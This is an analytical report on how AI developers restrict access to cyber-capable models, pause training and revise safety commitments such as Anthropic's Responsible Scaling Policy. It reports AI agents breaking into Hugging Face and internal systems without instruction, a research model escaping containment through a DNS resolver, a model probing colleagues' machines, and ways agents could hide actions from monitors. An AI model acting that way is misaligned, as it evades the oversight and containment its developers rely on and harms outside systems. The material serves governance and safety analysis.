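OpenAI divides access into more levels. In August 2026 it created two tiers of Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that members of Daybreak Blue can use general models for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red also covers more advanced defence and some offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the programme is meant to give trusted defenders the company's best models before attackers use similar ones on a large scale.

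In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved users, responded to 95% of requests connected with advanced security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model behind it, responded to 1.5%, and the version for Daybreak Blue, the lower access tier, responded to 2%. Honest experts often need this kind of help, since a working demonstration of an attack is a good way to persuade a software company to fix a flaw. Experts outside Daybreak Red are almost completely blocked from getting it, even if they belong to Daybreak Blue.

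On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its model Astra with extra training for security work. The model can find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI first offered it to selected customers in its Daybreak Red tier, and planned to extend access to the whole tier. It started small because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). The concern is well founded, since GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and built working attacks for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same tools.

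Astra itself has been on general sale since September, despite its Critical rating for hacking. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version can do defensive tasks, but OpenAI makes some of the model's hacking abilities harder to access than others. OpenAI's arrangement therefore resembles Anthropic's, except that approved customers get a specially trained model as well as looser restrictions. The extra training makes the model more useful to defenders, but also more dangerous if a customer is malicious.

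Vetting has to select trustworthy users as well as reduce their number. Suppose that one person in 10,000 wants to carry out a serious cyberattack. A filtered model with 10 million users would have 1,000 would-be attackers, and if the filters stopped 99% of them, ten would get help. Now suppose the developer offers an unfiltered model to 2,000 organisations with 50 users each. If its vetting is no better than chance, those 100,000 people will also include ten would-be attackers, and no filter will stop them. The narrow release is safer only if the developer can choose people who are less likely to do harm, and can detect stolen accounts and dishonest employees afterwards.

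### Why staff use is not a safe place to stop

A company that lets only its own staff use a model is still deploying it internally, so it still faces part of the deployment problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a review of both the model and its safeguards. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes how the protections change between stages.

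During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The models have not finished their safety training, and researchers may use them in large groups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI set to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

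Isolation becomes much less useful when staff start using a model in their daily work, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing such use, OpenAI tests the model for particular faults, such as a tendency to evade restrictions, and replays past coding tasks to see how it behaves. OpenAI applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in the public version. An automatic reviewer checks risky actions by coding agents, and the company monitors everything the model produces.

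OpenAI has reason to be careful, because its models have done harm before release. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping the model from customers did not protect the company.

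Models have also misbehaved during ordinary use by staff. OpenAI describes an unreleased model that took misaligned actions. The company built new monitoring and tested it by replaying some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one of these, the model explored other machines on the network without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. This did little harm, but a model with a hidden aim could use the same kind of access for sabotage.

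Staff use gives a developer evidence that it could not easily get from a test, because real work gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested. Records of that work can also make later tests more realistic. Campus Technology reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real, but some of the difference may be due to monitors missing more, since Astra's written reasoning can be harder to monitor.

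Outsiders usually see less of a model while only the developer's staff can use it. OpenAI brings in outside testers only for its most capable models, before their general release. An executive order in 2026 asked American developers to give new models to the government 30 days before general release, but that deadline doesn't apply to a model that is never released. The public may not even know that such a model exists. In August, Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report an internal model it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios.

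The developer can also use the model to build a stronger one. In August, Anthropic reported signs that its models' improvement at automated research was speeding up. A company that holds back a dangerous model might therefore reach the next one sooner, because its researchers use the first one every day. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

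Amodei has proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which covers research on making models more capable. Two weeks is enough to run many automated tests, but METR's May review came months after the release of the model it examined. A wait this short will help outside reviewers only if they already work inside the company. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

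In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing. He wanted to ensure that safety and security kept pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Models already on sale remained available.

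Anthropic needed both restrictions because better filters do little to prevent sabotage by a misaligned model. Limiting staff use reduces that risk directly. But both restrictions last until Anthropic is satisfied, and it has more to gain commercially from finding that its filters work than from finding that they don't.

### Objections to restricted access

Vetting tends to favour large companies, which have lawyers to complete the forms and are easier to check. CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners could use an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026. According to Fame Systems (2026), the wider Daybreak network includes IBM, Accenture, Cisco, PwC and KPMG. But attackers may be more interested in smaller targets, such as a small hospital or free software that two volunteers maintain.

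OpenAI says it wants to spread these benefits. Its cybersecurity action plan lists "democratizing cyber defense" first among five aims, Daybreak accepts individuals as well as organisations, and partners can build the models into products for their own clients. People without access can also benefit. GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and everyone who installs the fixes is safer. But someone with access has to decide that a program is worth examining, and perhaps nobody will choose the volunteers' project. A developer could answer much of this objection by reserving places for small organisations and paying for the checks itself.

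Restrictions may also achieve little if rivals soon release something equivalent. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that, within weeks of Mythos 5's launch, OpenAI had a model that beat it on a test of how well models find software flaws. But OpenAI restricted that model too. Anthropic and OpenAI now release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The episode is good evidence that abilities spread quickly between leading developers, but much weaker evidence that criminals get them as quickly.

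If another company published the weights of an equally capable model, restrictions would lose most of their value against misuse, and the developer could reasonably relax them. Until then, even a few months of restrictions can help if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Expecting someone to eventually remove a restriction is a poor reason to remove it now, for the same reason that a careless rival did not by itself justify haste in the worked example.

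Secrecy can also concentrate power. A company that keeps its strongest model for itself can use it for research, hacking and political advice that nobody else can get, which could help its leaders seize power in the way Karnofsky feared. The danger grows with the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use, so it is much greater when only staff have the model than under Anthropic's Fable arrangement, which gives the public most of the same abilities.

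General release does not remove this advantage, because the developer always has its newest model before anyone else. But a developer can reduce the secrecy without giving attackers access to the model. It can publish what its internal models can do, tell the government when it starts using them, and let outside evaluators watch how staff use them. Amodei wants a law that would require developers to admit such evaluators. Without such a law, each company decides how much outsiders see of its internal use.

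## Delaying or withholding a model

A developer may decide that even restricted access is too dangerous, or that it isn't ready to build a stronger model. People tend to call these decisions pauses, a term that covers four different acts: delaying a release, shelving a model, interrupting training, and not starting the next model. Each lowers a different risk, and a company can do any of them while continuing most of its other work.

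### Four kinds of pause

A developer that delays a release keeps a finished model from customers until its safeguards are stronger. During the delay, customers can't misuse the model, and it can't do harm in their systems if it is misaligned. But the developer's staff may still use the model, and someone may still steal it.

Shelving a model means never releasing it. This removes the risk from customers' use, but the developer gives up the revenue the model would have earned. The risk inside the company falls only if staff also stop using the model.

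Developers sometimes interrupt training because a model can do harm before training ends. In reinforcement learning, the stage in which the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well, the model may run programs and use tools. Stopping the run removes this danger at once and gives engineers time to repair the safeguards that contain the model, but it doesn't address the risk from models that customers already use.

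A developer can also delay training its next model. This postpones the dangers of a stronger model and gives security and alignment research time to catch up, but existing models remain as dangerous as before. Researchers may also find better training methods during the delay, so the next model may be more capable than if training had begun on time.

### OpenAI's halts

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI did all four in some form. On July 20, it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its best models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying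 its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates that pause to late July, so it had ended before OpenAI announced it on August 18. The pause gave OpenAI time for repairs, but people outside the company could not take it as a warning until it was over.

OpenAI continued most of its work during the two-week pause, including smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, while the company looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

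OpenAI used the time to isolate the systems where models run code and to cut its riskiest work off from the internet. It also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems that investigate them. If an alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

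Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It would slow the model's development and do more testing before any release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. In mid-August, OpenAI had still not moved many of the training runs and tests involving Astra to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first, which was sensible because halting all work would also halt the research that would make its models safer. Astra went on sale 27 days after the announcement.

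The new protections failed on September 20, 33 days after OpenAI announced them, when a research model got out of its test environment while working on an information-search task. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical ones computers use, and it used this to send queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

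This time OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then attacking its own defences again to look for others, rather than on a set date. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' systems. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with better alignment training.

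Training resumed on October 1, without live internet access. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic system has given the order.

During the halt, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats a full safety case as something to work towards. If OpenAI follows this advice, a run will stop unless someone can make an argument for continuing it.

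The September halt is good evidence that a company can find and fix real faults when it stops. But OpenAI had also improved its security after the July attack, and a model escaped anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the second round of repairs was enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reported that neither organisation had verified this. An outside check before training resumes would make a halt much more convincing.

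On September 28, while training was still suspended, OpenAI held back a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying is useful for long jobs, but it may also keep trying when it meets a restriction. OpenAI later shelved the model, and in November it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra.

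A developer that shelves one model and releases the next has to show that it fixed the fault and didn't just get a better test result. Suppose that several versions of a model share a hidden fault, and that a test misses it 20% of the time. If the developer keeps testing new versions until one passes, there is a 67% chance that a faulty model will pass within five attempts. OpenAI presumably changed more between versions than this example assumes, and nothing suggests that it simply kept retrying. But a developer should publish how many versions failed and what it changed, and keep some tests in reserve for the version it wants to release.

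### Anthropic's delay and how much time it buys

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the run will now begin in January instead of November. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

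Amodei regards six weeks as a substantial delay. In response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, which compares when AI would reach a given level of ability with and without the delay.

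Delaying a training run by six weeks can delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because research continues in the meantime. Staff can still use existing models to write code, run small experiments and improve the training methods, all of which will benefit the large run when it starts. The estimate of two and a half days, about 6% of six weeks, implies that progress towards dangerous capabilities will continue at about 94% of its normal speed during the delay. If progress depended entirely on large training runs, those capabilities would arrive the full six weeks late. The right figure depends on how much researchers can do without a new model, which is hard to measure from outside and may be changing quickly.

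Amodei and the AI Futures Project are also measuring different things. Anthropic's security staff have six more weeks to prepare before training starts, which may keep the model from being stolen or escaping. But a government that needs time to pass a law, or a hospital that needs to replace its software, gains only two or three days.

The 14-day wait is shorter but may achieve more, because it applies to every Anthropic model that advances the frontier and the waits add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added waits of this kind to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI development might accelerate. In this model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei has proposed for legislation, delayed it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best AI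 model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that developers should slow down enough for risk prevention to keep up, and that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In Gould and Bostock's model, the 14-day wait adds about a tenth of a year. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with simpler reasoning. It assumed six more generations of Claude after AI began to improve itself rapidly, so the waits would total 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them.

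These figures depend on speculative models of events that have not happened, so they are not reliable to the day. However, even considerable errors would not close the gap between 37 days and a year. Anthropic's measures are more a trial of methods for slowing down than a slowdown of the size Amodei wants.

### The case for stopping alone

A company could go much further and stop developing stronger models for a year, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI found important flaws in 11 days, but a year would give a company time for safety work that it cannot do while releasing a new model every few months, such as building secure facilities or running a large trial of whether models help people make weapons. Some alignment research might also catch up, although researchers could not study faults that appear only in stronger models.

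A company that decides on its own to stop also avoids the antitrust problem, because it has no agreement with competitors to defend. TechSpot reported that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported Amodei's call to slow down, his support helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Stopping could also make a warning more credible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Signing a statement requires little sacrifice. A company that gave up a year of new products would show that its leaders believed the danger was real, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would be unlikely to give up that much.

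By this standard, Anthropic's delay was a weak signal. Parekh noted that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have expected careful companies to do better under future regulation. But if a delay makes a company more valuable, it doesn't prove the company is willing to make sacrifices for safety.

Another argument for stopping is moral and does not depend on what rivals do. A chemist who refuses to make a poison has done the right thing even if another chemist makes it the next day. Similarly, someone might argue that a company should not expose billions of people to a risk they never accepted, even if other companies are less careful. This argument conflicts with Karnofsky's rule of taking whichever course is less risky.

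The comparison with the chemist works best if building powerful AI does nothing to protect people from other developers' AI. If a careful company's model would help stop a more dangerous model, refusing to build it may leave people in more danger. As in the worked example, this defence of building the model depends on how much protection it would provide.

### Karnofsky's case against

Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that a long unilateral pause would be a mistake for Anthropic. He expected some companies close behind the leaders to see it as an opportunity rather than a warning. He therefore rejected the common comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Players in that dilemma would cooperate if they could trust each other, but Karnofsky thought some of Anthropic's rivals would not want to slow down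 even if they trusted the others to do so.

Some arithmetic supports his concern. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps working at the same speed. If the leader stops for three months, the world's first model at the next level of danger arrives three months later. If it stops for a year, the rival gets there first, and the world has gained only four months. A company that stops alone can't delay the first such model by more than its lead. A company that isn't in the lead can't delay it at all, although it still avoids adding a dangerous model of its own. Stopping could also help the rival, since researchers who want to keep building may leave to join it.

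Karnofsky also argued that a company that paused in the grey zone would be asking governments to act on evidence that many experts found unpersuasive. He thought people would mostly take this as crying wolf. If nothing terrible happened during the pause, they might pay less attention to a later warning based on better evidence. Amodei has complained that even publishing work on risks gets Anthropic accused of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit. A dramatic pause would probably attract the same accusations.

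He also thought a leading company could negotiate from a stronger position. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without unduly slowing the industry. A leading company can show that it is by adopting the practice and staying ahead. Amodei makes a similar argument about influence over other companies. He asks people who choose Anthropic for its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and finds that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

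The argument from strength is the least convincing of the three, because it doesn't include a way to decide when a company should use its influence. A leading company can always expect to have more influence next year if it stays ahead. If it keeps waiting, it will have sped up the race without getting anything in return. Karnofsky's argument would be more persuasive if he named something Anthropic hoped to get from its position, and a date by which it would reconsider if it had failed to get it.

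Karnofsky wrote that a unilateral pause to sound the alarm could one day be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the political situation at the time. He also did not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible. He objected to committing the company to a unilateral pause in advance, and he believed it had not yet built a high-risk system. That belief is also his best answer to the moral argument, since a company is not taking part in a great harm if its models pose little danger. This answer depends on the company's own risk assessments.

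### The critics' replies

Critics who accept much of this can still object that the exception is too vague. Karnofsky gave no level of evidence at which he would favour stopping. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build, but a company following that standard could continue for years while unsure whether it was building AI safely.

One reply to the worry about crying wolf is that a pause can itself change what people believe. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Under this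 plan a pause is an opening offer, so it can be worthwhile even if most people are not yet convinced of the danger. But an offer from one company is much weaker than one from a country, because China would still face every other American developer.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it. A series of short delays may be enough if safety is mostly a matter of doing known things carefully. But if it requires discoveries that nobody has made, a six-week delay would make almost no difference, and a year's delay by a single company might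 not make much either.

Häggström wants AI development to stop. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, travelling at 90 kilometres an hour. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, then revised the figure to 85 after the November announcement. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car. The comparison is a good argument against small reductions in speed when nobody knows where the edge is. It is less useful for deciding what one company should do, because several companies are developing AI and a disaster caused by any of them could affect everyone. If one company stopped, that would remove one source of risk, but Häggström's conclusion requires all of them to stop.

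Amodei calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks the technology will bring great benefits, such as new medical treatments. During a ten-year halt, people would die of diseases that AI could have helped cure, and those deaths matter even if a catastrophe would be far worse. Lifland's plan addresses the first concern better than the second, since development could resume if China refuses to cooperate, but the benefits would be long delayed if China agrees.

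### What Anthropic's delay reveals about the argument

Nine months after Karnofsky argued against a long unilateral pause, Anthropic delayed its next training run without asking its rivals to do the same. This weakens any claim that competition prevents a leading company from slowing down. Anthropic had listed its shares only weeks earlier, and investors did not punish it for the delay. OpenAI also survived two halts and a shelved model within about three months.

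However, the delay does not refute Karnofsky. He was writing about stopping for long enough to keep risks low, which he thought might take years, and Amodei still rejects stopping for that long. If the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic has given up only two or three days of progress, its rivals have had little opportunity to exploit the delay.

Conditions had also changed since February. By late September, Altman had joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown and OpenAI had already suspended training, so Anthropic was no longer acting entirely alone. The evidence was also easier to understand. Agents had broken into real companies and government websites, so OpenAI did not need to persuade anyone of a theoretical danger when it stopped in September. Incidents like these can bring a company out of the grey zone, at least for the kind of harm that has occurred, but a company that relies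 on them has to wait until someone has been hurt.

The reaction to Anthropic's announcement is little evidence about the risk of crying wolf. Lifland and Häggström complained that the delay was too short, but both were already worried about AI. Karnofsky was concerned with how governments and the wider public would react, and they may respond differently, especially to a pause long enough to affect them.

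Better evidence may come from what other developers do before Anthropic's training run begins in January. If they start larger runs sooner or use the time to win over Anthropic's customers, Karnofsky's view of them will look more accurate. If some of them delay their own runs, slowing down may give a company more influence than he supposed, though it would be hard to tell whether they were following Anthropic's example or had security problems of their own.

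## Promising in advance what will be done

Karnofsky did not want to commit Anthropic to a pause in advance, but he had helped spread the idea of making such commitments. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model to decide what to do must make that decision while customers, investors and its researchers are eager for the release. Strict rules are easier to accept a year or two earlier, when nobody has to give anything up yet. In the worked example, a developer underestimated its model's risk and went ahead when it should have waited. An earlier rule might have stopped it, as long as the rule did not depend on the same mistaken estimate.

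An early promise also gives staff a definite target and lets outsiders check whether the developer does what it said it would do. But the developer has to write the promise when it knows least about the danger.

### The if-then commitment

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will have safeguards Y in place, and that it will delay development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. In a December 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to make sure that people could not easily use the model for this purpose. If the model's filters were too weak, the developer would have to hold it back until they improved.

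People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a promise. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice build a weapon should expect the promise to impose no burden, while someone who expects it next year gets a guarantee of protection. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that such promises would therefore win much wider support than a call for an immediate pause.

He worked with METR that year to develop the idea and present it to companies. He later said the main aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He did not expect companies to stop for long on their own. METR suggested an escape clause for a developer whose rivals were rushing ahead. The developer could continue after trying everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, but it would have to tell its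 staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Karnofsky explained the weapons example at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). By then, sixteen companies had said they would adopt similar frameworks before a 2025 international summit in France. He suggested an escape clause in that paper too, for when a developer outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model.

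Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these early promises to a start-up's first product, which the company releases unfinished and then improves. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents, but nobody could do this for AI systems that did not yet exist. He thought mature methods might take decades to develop. Critics would therefore do better to ask how often companies revised their promises, and whether they resolved open questions, than to complain about a lack of rigour.

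This is a sensible way to improve a test or a filter. It works less well for a promise to stop, because people rely on such a promise only if they expect the developer to keep it when doing so becomes difficult.

### From version 1 to version 2.2

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for it to protect. Anthropic described the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them later.

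The second version, released in October 2024, was more flexible. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished its latest round of testing three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

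In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections, Anthropic dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It argued that a novice was more likely to get help with a weapon through a widely shared jailbreak than from stolen weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

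Karnofsky began pushing for a new approach in February 2025 and led the rewrite. Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund compared it with the earlier versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Delay, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to delay |
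| Weapons help for novices | ASL-3 protections | The same protections |
| Theft by foreign states | Protection required at higher capability levels | Protection recommended to the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Left out |
| Overall risk | No regular public assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

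Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. The most important change separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought every leading developer should do. For example, it recommends that a developer with a model able to automate AI research make a strong argument that even the developer's chief executive could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

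The Roadmap contains Anthropic's goals for its own security, alignment, safeguards and policy work, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress, and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot achieve it. Some goals were much easier than others. One of the easier ones was to launch ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic (2026) reported doing 37 days after it released the policy. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The October edition includes a plan to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

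Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought this wise, and gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI made research much faster but other problems slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

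### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Karnofsky's main complaint was that the old policy required whatever would make the risk low, so some of its requirements could not be met. He had expected companies to revise such requirements as they learned more. But at Anthropic, people came to treat the policy as almost sacred, and he found it very hard to change.

He had felt pressure to conclude that models were below the higher thresholds, because he thought the delay after crossing one could badly damage the company and do the public little good. He did not think this pressure had led anyone to make unreasonable judgements.

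Anthropic (2026) gave a related reason when it announced the new version. It had hoped to use each threshold crossing to persuade governments and other companies to act, but in the grey zone, where it was unsure whether a model had crossed, it could not make a strong case for others to add safeguards.

A more flexible policy would also reduce the empty compliance that Karnofsky worried about, and let staff move to more useful work. He did not think the change would reduce their motivation much, because in his experience the old policy had never made people put safety goals above everything else. They were motivated because everyone knew the company had announced a goal and its leaders supported it. Staff who missed it would face embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews.

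After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues would remind staff who wanted to loosen a filter that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is good evidence that publicity can discourage small retreats, even without any threat to stop, but much weaker evidence that it could hold back a model worth billions of dollars.

### The escape clause

The old policy already gave Anthropic a way to avoid stopping. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from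 its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

Anthropic could have kept its promises and used this clause when necessary. Some people hoped that using it would alarm the public, but Karnofsky expected that most people would not find evidence from the grey zone frightening. Anthropic would announce that AI had become dangerous and carry on, nothing would happen, and other companies would learn that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought Anthropic might need the clause soon, and that changing the policy beforehand, with an explanation, would set a better example.

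He also wanted to avoid giving staff two plans. If staff had to prepare for attacks by foreign states under the old policy and make many smaller improvements under the Roadmap, managers would have to say which plan to follow. Telling staff to follow the Roadmap would have undermined the old policy anyway.

Williams and Freund also thought a company relying on the clause would be tempted to argue that its model added little to the existing danger, even when it added a lot. They preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. But the clause also required Anthropic to make a public admission and lobby for regulation at a particular moment. The new policy has similar requirements only if Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and cites its rivals as part of its reason for going ahead. Anthropic must then describe its lobbying in a Risk Report, which will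 probably attract less attention than a broken promise would have.

### Clauses about competitors

Version 3.0 replaced the escape clause with three promises that depend on what rivals do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it loses its lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The third promise is to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at a reasonable cost, though not necessarily to delay.

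These clauses do not cover the case that worried Karnofsky most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If Anthropic has five competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all five do so is about 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them. In the remaining cases, it has promised nothing about delay unless it is clearly ahead.

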